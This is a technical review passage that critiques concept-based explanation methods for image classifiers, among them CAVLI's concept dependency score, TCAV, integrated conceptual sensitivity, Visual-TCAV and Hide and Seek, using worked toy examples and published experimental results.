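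This makes the sign of the score hard to interpret. A positive CDS can mean either that the concept favours the class and the maps agree, or that the concept counts against the class and the maps disagree. Reporting γ and S(x) separately would resolve the ambiguity without extra computation.

The CDS also lacks TCAV's natural baseline of 0.5. Reversing a random CAV leaves its CDS unchanged, so the scores of random directions need not average zero. An auditor can't call a mean CDS of 0.11 evidence of dependence without knowing the scores of CAVs trained on random images for the same photographs.

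The CDS also lacks a known scale. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that conceptual sensitivities have this problem, and that TCAV avoids it by counting signs. The CDS doesn't avoid it, because it depends on the size of the sensitivities. Suppose an engineer doubles every activation at the chosen layer and halves the weights that the next layer applies to them. The network gives the same output for every image, but every sensitivity and every CDS is half as large. A score of 0.45 in one network and 0.23 in another therefore doesn't establish that the first depends more on the concept. Comparing concepts within one network, layer and class is safer, provided that all the CAVs have length one.

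### What the concept map shows

The first surrogate fits the sensitivity of the class score, so α shows which regions raise or lower the effect that a little more grass would have on the "cow" score. These regions need not contain any grass, although Shukla and colleagues describe α as the degree to which the model associates each region with the concept.

The two-number network from earlier gives an extreme case. Its cow logit is h = 6a₁ − a₁² + 2a₂, and its sensitivity to grass is 5.2 − 1.2a₁. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) when the whole photograph is hidden. Revealing the grass adds (1.2, 1.6), which is two units along the grass direction. Revealing the head adds (0, 3), and revealing the sky adds nothing.

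| Region | Effect on the sensitivity (α) | Effect on the cow logit (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.44 | 6.56 |
| Head | 0 | 6.00 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 |

Grass is the only region that contains the concept, and it contributes the most to the logit. But its coefficient in the concept map is negative, because each additional bit of grass helps less than the last. The correlation γ is −0.57, the sensitivity of the full photograph is 2.56, and the CDS is about −1.4. The score can turn negative for a classifier that relies heavily on a concept whenever the concept's effect levels off, as it did on the plateaus described earlier.

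An auditor can map where the network detects grass without using the class score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes the output of the linear classifier behind the CAV, v · a + b, and divides it among the layer's positions, spreading the offset b evenly. The values in the map therefore add up to the classifier's output. In CAVLI, fitting the first surrogate to v · f(x) instead of the sensitivity would serve the same purpose.

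Such a map may still highlight an unexpected region. A CAV for "building" put much of its weight on the upper left corner of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. If so, a high overlap with that map would mean that the decision uses the sky, even though the score is labeled "building".

The decision map also depends on the attribution method. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranks six concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict concepts and then derive the class from them. The ranking is based on how much of each concept's attribution falls inside the image region people marked for that concept, and it is repeated with three gradient-based attribution methods. The average rank correlation between the methods was 0.16, 0.62 and 0.10 on the three datasets, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. CAVLI compares two maps rather than a map and a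 human-marked region, but an auditor who replaced LIME with another method in steps 6 and 7 could well reach a different conclusion about which classifier depends on grass.

### Logits or probabilities

The CDS can be undefined at the penultimate layer, where Shukla and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments. If only a linear layer follows and the class output is a logit, the gradient is constant, so every masked copy has the same sensitivity, w · v. The first surrogate then has no variation to fit, and all the coefficients in α are zero. Computing the correlation γ requires dividing by the spread of α, which is also zero.

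With probabilities, the score exists but α has a different defect. Take a classifier with two classes, and let p be the probability of "cow". The sensitivity is then

S = p(1 − p)(w · v),

as Schrouff and colleagues show in an appendix. The concept enters only through the number w · v, which is the same for every copy. All the differences between copies come from p, the prediction itself.

To illustrate the consequence, we treat the outputs for the earlier three-region photograph as probabilities and set w · v to 2 for grass. These outputs did not depend on the sky.

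| Visible | Probability of "cow" | Sensitivity to grass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Head | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| Grass | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Head and grass | 0.85 | 0.255 |

With equal weights for all copies, α is 0.14 for the head, 0.02 for the grass and 0 for the sky, so the concept map for grass is brightest on the cow's head. The map's correlation with the decision map (0.50, 0.30, 0) is 0.87, and the CDS is 0.87 × 0.255 = 0.22.

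If the concept is eyeglasses instead of grass and w · v is −2, the concept map is the same with the signs reversed, γ is −0.87, the sensitivity is −0.255 and the CDS is again 0.22. In such a classifier, every concept has the same map apart from a multiplier. The scores of two concepts on one photograph can therefore differ only because of the absolute value of w · v, which an auditor can compute without any masked copies.

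With more than two classes, the connection is looser. The sensitivity of the probability pₖ of class k is

pₖ(wₖ · v − Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ · v),

where the sum runs over all the classes. As different regions disappear, different competitors gain probability, so the maps for two concepts can differ. The common factor pₖ remains, however. Any copy that the network no longer recognises as a cow has a sensitivity close to zero for every concept, so α partly repeats β.

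Shukla and colleagues' notation does not make clear which output they used. They write the sensitivity as the gradient of h, which they call the layer's activation function, and apply it to the layer's "output logits". Existing software does not follow a single convention either. Kim and colleagues define conceptual sensitivity on the logit, as does the documentation of Xplique, an open-source library from the DEEL research programme. But a programmers' forum thread, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes TCAV code whose gradient points in the direction that lowers the class probability, and which then counts negative dot products instead of positive ones.

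Aslam and colleagues prove that a single CAV's TCAV score must be 0 or 1 with logits and a linear last layer, but the scores in the CAVLI experiments lie between 0.12 and 0.93. Averaging over several CAVs could produce intermediate scores, but it would not make γ computable. The finite CDS values therefore suggest that the experiments used probabilities, the gradient of a training loss, or an earlier layer than "penultimate" implies. Anyone repeating the experiments should first check that the sensitivities vary between masked copies, and then that the concept maps for unrelated concepts look different.

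### Zebras and basketball

The main evidence for the CDS is a comparison with TCAV. Shukla and colleagues reasoned that the CDS captures how far decisions depend on concepts if its average over many photographs correlates with the TCAV score. They tested three networks on two ImageNet classes, "zebra" and "basketball", with 100 images per set. Each cell below gives the mean CDS followed by the TCAV score.

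| Zebra | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | InceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.84 |
| Grassland | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.71 |
| Indoor | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.48 | −0.13 / 0.43 |
| Horse | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.35 |

| Basketball | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | InceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
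| Jersey | 0.38 / 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.46 | 0.05 / 0.31 |
| Female | −0.03 / 0.26 | −0.20 / 0.45 | 0.09 / 0.31 |
| Race | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.73 | 0.18 / 0.57 |

The paper's text contradicts its zebra table. The text reports that stripes had the highest mean CDS in GoogLeNet and ResNet, and that InceptionNet associated zebras more strongly with grassland. In the table, grassland is highest in GoogLeNet and ResNet, and stripes are highest in InceptionNet. The text also gives "indoor" the lowest score in both GoogLeNet and ResNet, but in the table "horse" is lower in GoogLeNet and the two are tied in ResNet. The text lists two concepts, "zigzagged" and "dotted", that are not in the table. The 2025 thesis repeats both the text and the numbers.

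Swapping the CDS values for stripes and grassland would fix the first contradiction, so the two sets of values may have been mixed up. This matters for an audit because the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether GoogLeNet's zebra decisions depend more on the animal or on its surroundings.

Shukla and colleagues conclude that the CDS follows a similar trend to TCAV, but they don't report a correlation. The 12 pairs of values printed in each table give a correlation of about 0.61 for zebras and 0.75 for basketball. If the CDS values for stripes and grassland were swapped, the zebra correlation would be 0.57. These estimates are imprecise because each uses only 12 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a 95% interval for the 0.61 correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.88, but they are not independent, since the same four concepts recur in all three networks.

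Some cells are odd. For "indoor" in GoogLeNet, the TCAV score of 0.12 implies that the sensitivity was positive for only about 12% of zebra photographs, yet the mean CDS is 0.13, close to the value for stripes. A few photographs with large positive scores could explain this. Another possible explanation is that many photographs had both a negative sensitivity and a negative γ, so the signs cancelled.

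### Why agreement with TCAV proves little

Even a correlation of 0.9 would be weak support, partly because the two measures are calculated from mostly the same quantities. Both use the same CAV, and the CDS includes the sensitivity whose sign TCAV counts. If the CAV for grassland pointed towards daylight, both scores would be wrong in the same way. The comparison also doesn't test γ, the part that CAVLI adds. If γ were fixed at 1, the mean CDS would equal the mean sensitivity, which would probably agree with TCAV too. A more informative comparison would check whether the CDS predicts something that S(x) alone does not.

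TCAV is also an unreliable reference for checking a new score. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to recognise whether a bar was horizontal or vertical, using images in which the bar's colour, red or green, was unrelated to its orientation. Changing the colour altered the output by only 0.001 on average, so the network hardly used it. But linear classifiers could read the colour perfectly from all three layers, and the TCAV score for colour was significant in two of them. A new score that agreed with TCAV on this network would therefore be wrong too. Goyal and colleagues had suspected that a correlation between colour and class caused a similar result, but the images in this experiment had no such correlation.

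Through v, the CDS would also inherit any entanglement between concepts, such as the one that Nicolson and colleagues produced between "red" and "triangle".

Finally, the comparison uses class averages, but CAVLI is meant to explain individual decisions. If grass mattered in half of the cow photographs and the score were high only for the other half, the class average would be the same as if the score were right for every photograph.

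Shukla and colleagues built the race CAV from photographs of African American faces and found a positive CDS for basketball, 0.18 to 0.24. They present this as confirming an earlier finding by Schrouff and colleagues that basketball decisions are correlated with race, but that study contains evidence on both sides. The CDS agrees with its TCAV score of 0.91 for a race concept that contrasted darker-skinned with lighter-skinned players. However, TCAV is the measure that Schrouff and colleagues were criticising. Their own measure, which integrates gradients, gave race scores indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, though they caution that this doesn't prove the network unbiased.

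### A smile classifier trained on biased data

The second experiment comes closer to a test with a known answer. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "male". Shukla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a subset they chose so that women were more often smiling and men more often not. They then averaged the CDS over four groups of test images.

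| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Not smiling | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The average is highest for smiling women and lowest for smiling men, which Shukla and colleagues regard as consistent with the bias in the training data. A classifier that had learned to use gender should find extra evidence for a smile in a woman's face and extra evidence against a smile in a man's face. But the average for men who are not smiling is only 0.005, lower than for women who are not smiling, so the results fit only the first of these expectations.

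The differences are also tiny, and the paper gives no margin of error. Because the scores have no common scale, we can't tell whether 0.013 is small for this network. The paper includes no second classifier trained on balanced data, so we can't see what the four averages look like without the bias. This control would have been easy to add, since the researchers had already chosen the training set by hand.

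If the score used probabilities at the last layer, confidence alone could produce the pattern. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 when the classifier is 99% sure and 0.029 when it is 97% sure. A group in which the classifier was slightly less certain could therefore have a CDS nearly three times as high, even if the classifier used gender in the same way for both groups. Comparing photographs with similar predicted probabilities would rule this out.

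### Overlap and cause

Shukla's thesis describes several limits of the method, including that the auditor must choose the concepts beforehand. CAVLI does not search for concepts or indicate which ones matter most for a given photograph. If a cow classifier relies on fence posts and the auditor tests grass, trees and sky, all three scores may be low without revealing the reliance on fence posts. A low total doesn't show that a relevant concept was left out either, because the scores are not shares of the evidence.

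Elisha and colleagues automate this choice. In their method, a language and vision model proposes a list of attributes for each class, and a segmentation model looks for each attribute in photographs of that class. The method keeps the attributes that occur often and together cover enough of the object. This saves work and avoids some blind spots. But the coverage requirement favors parts of the object, such as "floppy ears", over background, such as grass, so an auditor looking for shortcuts would have to relax it.

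The more basic limit is that an overlap is only an association. The thesis describes the masked copies as counterfactuals because they show what the classifier would predict if a region were absent, and this holds for the decision map, which records the effect of hiding regions. But hiding a region removes everything in it, and CAVLI links the region to the concept by correlation. The thesis therefore places the method at association, the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", below intervention and counterfactuals.

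In its example, a photograph of a smiling face, the regions the network associates with smiling may largely coincide with those it associates with skin colour, since both involve the cheeks and mouth. Both concepts could then get a high CDS even if the classifier used only one of them. Using more superpixels or masked copies would not separate them, because any mask that hides the smile also hides the skin around it. Separating them requires a pair of photographs with the same smile but different skin colours.

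## Measuring a concept's share of a prediction with gradients

The CDS compares two maps, so it does not measure how much of the cow logit came from grass. A more direct method moves from a baseline activation to the photograph's activation and attributes to grass the part of the change in the logit that comes from movement along the grass CAV. This is Integrated Gradients applied to a layer's activation instead of to the pixels.

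### Integrating along the CAV

Schrouff and colleagues call the result integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). If a is the photograph's activation, a′ the baseline's and v a CAV of length one, then

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα.

The first factor is the distance from the baseline to the photograph in the concept's direction. The second is the average conceptual sensitivity along the straight line between them. Schrouff and colleagues take h to be the class probability, but using the logit simplifies the arithmetic.

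In the two-number network, h = 6a₁ − a₁² + 2a₂ and the grass direction is (0.6, 0.8). The photograph with activation (5, 1) has a logit of 7 and a sensitivity to grass of −0.8, so a little more grass would lower the logit. Along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 1), the average gradient is (1, 2) and the average sensitivity is 2.2. The photograph lies 3.8 units along the grass direction, so ICS is 3.8 × 2.2 = 8.36. Grass raised the logit substantially overall, even though its effect levelled off and reversed before the line reached the photograph.

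The score of 8.36 is larger than the logit's total rise of 7. The direction perpendicular to grass contributes the remaining −1.36. Contributions from perpendicular directions always add up to the total, but the CAVs of real concepts are seldom perpendicular. If sunshine had the direction (1, 0), its ICS would be 5, and the scores for grass and sunshine would add up to 13.36, which is more than the total rise of 7.

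With a fixed baseline, reversing the CAV changes neither ICS nor the CDS. ICS is easier to interpret because, with a CAV for "grass rather than sand", it measures what the photograph's position between sand and grass contributed to the output. The sign of (a − a′) · v shows which side of the baseline the photograph is on.

### What counts as the absence of grass

Schrouff and colleagues tried several baselines meant to carry no information, including a black image, a white image, noise, and the nearest activation at which the network is undecided. They also proposed a concept-forgetting baseline, a′ = a − λv, which starts from the photograph's activation a and moves back λ units along the CAV. Only the concept changes on this path, so ICS equals h(a) − h(a′) and needs no integration.

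For the photograph at (5, 1), the choice of baseline decides both the size and the sign of the score.

| Baseline | Activation | Logit | ICS for grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activation | (0, 0) | 0 | 8.36 |
| Concept-forgetting, λ = 1 | (4.4, 0.2) | 7.44 | −0.44 |
| Concept-forgetting, λ = 5 | (2, −3) | 2 | 5.00 |

With λ = 1, the score measures the effect of the last bit of grass, which lowered the logit. With λ = 5, it measures the effect of removing more grass than the photograph contains, if (0, 0) means no grass. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small λ makes every score small and that a large λ can make every direction look relevant. They did not work out how to choose λ.

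An activation without grass may also not match that of any photograph without grass. Schrouff and colleagues found that an image could look the same as the original yet produce an activation with the concept flipped, with no change in the prediction. They therefore do not regard ICS as an estimate of the causal effect that Goyal and colleagues defined.

### Coloured bars and pasted objects

The first test used the network that sorts bars by orientation and hardly responds to their colour. ICS for colour was close to zero. For orientation, it was close to 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones.

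To compare the measures more systematically, Schrouff and colleagues trained a second network to recognise colour. They took a concept's score in the network whose task depends on it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. This contrast should be 0.5 for TCAV, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, a larger contrast is better. With a black baseline, the ICS contrast for colour was 0.41, 0.45 and 0.56 in the three layers, while the TCAV contrast was 0.93, 0 and 1.

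Colour is the harder case because the orientation network encodes colour perfectly without using it. The orientation results are less informative because linear classifiers could barely read orientation from the colour network. The orientation CAVs in that network were therefore nearly random, and a low score for a random direction proves little.

The second test used images more like a cow on grass. In its 90,000 training images, objects such as dogs and backpacks were pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every object equally common in every scene. The researchers trained one network to identify the object and another to identify the scene. The table gives the range of ICS contrasts for three objects and three scenes in ResNet-50.

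| Layer | Concept-forgetting, λ = 100 | Black image | Undecided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Last convolutional block | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Block before it | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |

At the output layer, ICS separated relevant from irrelevant concepts with all three baselines. The TCAV contrasts at that layer were mostly 0 or 1, and for four of the six concepts the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. But the size of the ICS contrast varied more than tenfold with the baseline, and with two of the baselines it was almost zero one or two blocks earlier. The meaning of an ICS of 0.05 therefore depends on the baseline and the layer.

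Part of the reason is that the CAV appears in both factors, so an error in its direction counts twice. For the last layer of a two-class network, with the undecided baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5),

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the class weights and p is the predicted probability. At an angle of 60 degrees, even a completely certain prediction gives only 0.125. Estimated CAVs are least reliable in wide layers with few examples. On the bars, reducing the number of examples per activation entry from 30 to 0.1 lowered the contrast from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example images helped with the concept-forgetting baseline but hardly at all with the black one.

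A low ICS in an early layer is thus weak evidence that the classifier ignores grass. A better test is to compare it with the ICS of CAVs fitted to the same images with shuffled concept labels. In an EfficientNet, the TCAV scores for zebras were 0.0002 for "zigzagged" and 0.18 for "dotted", which would usually mean that both concepts make a zebra prediction less likely. Their ICS values overlapped with those of the shuffled CAVs, so the apparent effects may have been too small to matter.

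### Do the scores help people predict the classifier?

Schrouff and colleagues also recruited 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group saw no explanations, a second saw the distribution of ICS over the whole class, and a third saw both that distribution and the scores for each picture.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses | Agreement between participants (κ) |
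|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Whole class | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Whole class and single picture | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

The scores for single pictures clearly helped participants, but perhaps not by identifying the right concepts. In the formula above, every concept's ICS grows with the network's confidence, so participants could have inferred the prediction from the size of the scores alone. For one picture, of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero and the network had not predicted "zebra". Some participants asked whether they could trust zeros as a sign of a negative prediction. The improvement was also smallest on the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, which are the ones an auditor most needs explained. It was from 68% to 74% and was not statistically significant.

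### From feature maps to a share

ICS gives one number per concept and photograph but does not show where the concept is. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add a map. Their method, whose current version dates from 2026, works on any convolutional layer that produces feature maps:

1. Compute the CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions. The resulting pooled CAV has one number, pᵢ, for each feature map Fᵢ.
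2. Add up the photograph's feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero. This gives the raw concept map, M = ReLU(Σ pᵢFᵢ).
3. Rescale the map with a lower bound taken from the contrast examples and an upper bound taken from the concept examples, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps, from a baseline of zeros, with the class logit as the output.
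5. Discard negative attributions. Scale the rest so that they add up to the rise in this class's logit divided by the largest rise for any class. For the class whose logit rose most, the sum is 1.
6. Set negative entries of the pooled CAV to zero and divide the others by the largest.
7. At each position, add up the attributions with these weights, multiply by the rescaled concept map, and sum over all positions.

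The bounds in step 3 keep the map dark when the concept is absent. In a test with a planted letter "C", the map averaged 0.003 on images without the letter. When the researchers instead rescaled each map using its own minimum and maximum, the average rose to 0.44.

Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid and two feature maps, F₁ for grassy texture and F₂ for fur. The cow logit is the sum of 0.5F₁ + F₂ over the four positions, and it rises more than any other class's logit. The pooled CAV for grass is (2, 1), so the weights in step 6 are 1 and 0.5. The CAV may have a fur component because some example photographs contained animals. The bounds are 3 and 8.

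| Position | F₁ | F₂ | Raw concept map | Rescaled map | Attribution of F₁ | Attribution of F₂ | Counted for grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Grass and legs | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The last row contributes 0.4 × (1 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.09, which brings the attribution for grass to 0.37. The mask correctly excludes the head, even though the fur map has a positive weight. But about a third of the last row's contribution comes from the fur on the legs.

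The figure of 0.37 depends partly on the example images, so it does not mean that 37% of the evidence for cow came from grass. If the example images had shown lusher meadows and raised the upper bound from 8 to 13, the rescaled map would have been 0.5 and 0.2 at the two grassy positions. The attribution would then have been 0.19, half as much, for the same classifier and photograph. Comparing attributions between photographs for one concept is safer than comparing them between concepts, because each concept has its own bounds.

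The method can still help identify concepts to test. De Santis and colleagues describe a ResNet that classified an image of an ox as a dalmatian, with "spotted" accounting for more than half of the dalmatian logit. In VGG16, grass had some importance for a photograph of a golf ball, while the pixel maps mainly highlighted the ball. Removing the spots or the grass from these images would show whether the predicted labels depend on them.

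### Letters planted in photographs

To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a tag, a letter in a coloured square, to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Cucumbers got a "C", taxis a "T" and zebras a "Z". The square's size and position varied at random.

They then tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged images per class, with a "T" on cucumbers, a "Z" on taxis and a "C" on zebras. A network that relies on the object should still classify these images correctly, while one that relies on the tag should predict the class the letter stands for. This is a better reference than Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, which tested images without captions but not images with the wrong captions.

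Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks then classified as taxis. As accuracy on cucumbers fell, the attribution to the cucumber itself also fell, while the attribution to the "T" rose. For taxis, accuracy stayed high in every network except the one trained only on tagged images, in which the attribution to the taxi itself was close to zero.

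TCAV gave the expected scores for the network trained without tags. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both objects and tags even where accuracy had collapsed, so an auditor could not have told which mattered more. But this comparison may have put TCAV at an unusual disadvantage, because the researchers used the last convolutional layer, which is followed by averaging over positions. If only a linear step follows the averaging, a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. Integrated Gradients would also reduce to activation times weight, so the experiment would have tested the use of magnitudes and the mask but not the integration.

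The "Z" tag exposed a different difficulty. The network trained only on tagged images had learned to label any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". The attribution of the "Z" was correctly close to zero, but a map of the concepts present in an image cannot show that the network relies on the absence of others. The researchers identified the rule from the network's behaviour on test images. It would be just as hard to tell from the attribution of grass that a cow classifier relied on the absence of water.

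De Santis and colleagues also tested four larger networks, using 49 concept-class pairs and 200 images per pair. They gradually removed the component along the pooled CAV from the feature maps and recorded the logit. In the ImageNet version of ResNet, restoring the component raised the logit by an average of 4.23 across the steps for the concepts with the highest attribution, 0.49 for those ranked second and 0.02 for those ranked third. The ranking therefore predicts the effect of intervening on the activation. But the attribution and the intervention use the same CAV, so their agreement does not confirm that the CAV represents the concept.

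The scores were also less sensitive to the baseline than ICS was. Replacing the zeros with an average activation or with noise barely changed the order of the images, with average rank correlations of at least 0.97 in each network. The rescaling in step 5 probably helps, because it removes differences in the overall size of the attributions. Cutting the integration steps from 300 to 20 changed the scores by less than 0.002 on average.

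### Shares that do not add up

De Santis and colleagues caution against adding up the attributions of different concepts. In the 2 × 2 example, a CAV for "lawn" might be almost identical to the one for "grass" and also get an attribution of 0.37. A third such CAV, for "meadow", would bring the total to 1.11. One concept can also contain another, as a car contains wheels.

For the same reason, an auditor cannot tell from the scores whether a relevant concept has been left out, and the same is true of the CDS. Measuring how much the tested concepts leave unexplained requires a different construction. *FaCT* (2025) introduces a network whose logit is by design a sum of concept contributions, so the method cannot be used on a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) integrates gradients over the amounts of automatically extracted concepts in an activation.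 By completeness, its scores add up to a change in the classifier's output for the activation rebuilt from those concepts, but they omit whatever the concepts fail to rebuild.

Another limitation of Visual-TCAV is that it discards negative attributions. If sand lowers the cow logit, its attribution for "cow" may be zero, the same as for an irrelevant concept. *Contrastive Concept Importance* keeps the sign and explains the difference between two logits, such as "cow" minus "camel", which helps an auditor find out why the classifier predicted one label rather than another.

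The map is harder to interpret for vision transformers. In a convolutional network, a position in a feature map mostly reflects the corresponding part of the photograph. A transformer repeatedly mixes information between patches, so the activation at a grassy patch may contain evidence about the cow. De Santis and colleagues have not yet tested their method on transformers.

### Replacing the example images

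Collecting examples of every concept is laborious, and two related methods avoid it. One of them, *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), attaches a small branch to the classifier and trains it to imitate CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. The auditor can then type "grass" instead of collecting photographs of it. The gradient of the branch's score for that word supplies the weights for a concept map, much as the class gradient does in Grad-CAM. To measure the concept's contribution, *CE-FAM* replaces up to 20 of the feature maps most important to the concept with a neutral value, one after another, and records how far the class probability falls. It uses this masking instead of integrating gradients, and it allows negative contributions.

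Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the concept maps for ResNet-50 with regions that people had outlined. They counted a map as a hit if its accuracy was more than halfway between that of a random region and that of a perfect one. When each method was judged on its top-ranked map, theirs had a hit rate of 14.9%, against 10.5% and 4.8% for two methods that link a concept to a single feature map. In a vision transformer, its hit rate was 19.3%, against less than 2% for both rivals. These are clear improvements, but most maps still missed. For colours in ResNet-50, the hit rate was only 4.4%, against 15.4% for the better rival. This matters if the suspected shortcut is a colour, such as the green of grass, rather than the grass itself.

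No reference values exist for the contributions, so they could be checked only on examples. In one, ResNet-50 had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and the concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the "indigo bunting" prediction. When the yellow patches were masked, ResNet-50 labelled the bird correctly. This supports the explanation for that photograph, although the mask also removed other features of the patches besides their colour.

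ConEx, Elisha and colleagues' method of multiplying a concept map by a relevance map, also finds its concepts automatically. Visual-TCAV builds each CAV from whole images, but ConEx uses segments cut out of photographs, which should keep daylight and cows out of a CAV for grass. For its relevance map, ConEx replaces Integrated Gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time.

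In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx had an insertion area of 59.1% and a deletion area of 8.5%. The best of eight pixel-based methods had 58.0% and 9.5%, and Grad-CAM had 54.8% and 12.7%. In a separate comparison, ConEx's results worsened from 59.2% and 8.3% to 57.0% and 10.6% when its CAVs were built from whole images, as in Visual-TCAV, so using segments seems worth the effort. For vision transformers, ConEx provides only class-level results, without maps for individual photographs.

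However, good deletion scores are limited evidence. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) points out that attribution methods have done well on such tests and then failed sanity checks. ConEx's insertion and deletion tests also used the final map, which combines all the concepts for a class. That map could rank regions correctly even if the method divided credit wrongly between two concepts in the same region, such as the colour and texture of grass.

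## Hiding or swapping the concept and watching the output

An auditor can also hide or replace the grass in a photograph and run the classifier again. This tests reliance more directly than the earlier scores do and, like LIME, needs only the classifier's outputs, not gradients or CAVs. However, it is hard to change the grass without changing anything else in the photograph.

### Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate the removal with SigLIP, a vision-language model that, like CLIP, uses one vector space for images and text. The auditor supplies a phrase for each concept, such as "grass", and a collection of unlabelled images. The method then has six steps:

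1. Compute the phrase's vector. Subtract the average vector of many unrelated words, because SigLIP places text and images in different parts of the space, and make the vectors of all the tested concepts perpendicular to one another.
2. Retrieve the 50 images whose vectors are most similar to the concept vector.
3. Divide each image into square patches and compute each patch's similarity to the concept vector.
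4. Select the patches whose similarity exceeds μ + 1.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch similarities.
5. Hide the selected patches with each of seven fills and keep the copy that hides the concept best.
6. Run the classifier on the original and on that copy, and record the drop in the class probability.

The fills are blur, black, white, a neutral average colour, noise, blurred noise and a hue shift. The hue shift turns each colour into its complement but leaves edges and texture intact. The method subtracts each masked copy's SigLIP vector from the original image's and picks the fill whose difference vector points most nearly in the concept's direction.

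If M(x) is the class probability for image x and x̃ is the masked copy, the scores are

local score = M(x) − M(x̃),

global score = (1/K) Σ [M(xᵢ) − M(x̃ᵢ)] / s,

where K is the number of retrieved images and s is the standard deviation of their local scores. Tokas and colleagues divide by s to push concepts with erratic local scores down the ranking. The table shows what this does for two concepts with three images each.

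| Concept | Drops in the probability of "cow" | Average drop | s | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Fence | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.0 |

The fence ranks first, although hiding the grass lowers the probability almost seven times as much. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the ranks of concepts rather than their scores, but here the division reversed the ranks. It is safer to report the average drop as well.

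Using probabilities also makes effects look small when the classifier is confident, so an auditor who can obtain logits should use them. For example, if hiding the grass lowers the cow logit from 9 to 7 and the logit for the only other class, "sheep", stays at 3, the local score computed from probabilities is only 0.016.

The threshold in step 4 works better for concepts that cover a small part of the image than for those that cover a large part. Suppose half the patches in a photograph show grass and have a similarity of 0.3, and the other half have 0.1. Then μ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.35, so the method selects nothing. With only two similarity values, it can select the grass only if grass covers less than about 31% of the image. Real similarities vary more, so the method would probably hide the most typical patches of grass and leave much of the rest visible.

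The retrieved images show the concept but not necessarily the class. For "grass", they might show football pitches, where the probability of "cow" is close to zero with or without the grass. To study decisions about cows, the auditor should supply only photographs of cows.

The method may shift the region's hue in one image and paint the region black in the next, so the average can mix the effect of losing the green with the effect of losing the grass altogether. Applying only the hue shift to every image, in a separate run, would help distinguish a classifier that uses colour from one that uses texture.

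### The comparison with TCAV

Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek with TCAV and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs), surrogates that predict the classifier's output from concept scores. They used 26 concepts and two classes ("attractive" and "male") from CelebA, and 103 concepts and 20 classes from COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes.

For each concept, the reference score is the average drop in the class probability when the concept's region is painted black in 100 images that show it. The regions came from existing outlines of facial features for CelebA, and from a detector and a segmentation model for COCO-Stuff. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's global scores and this reference.

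| Dataset and classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | PCBM using SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.163 |
| COCO-Stuff, vision transformer | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

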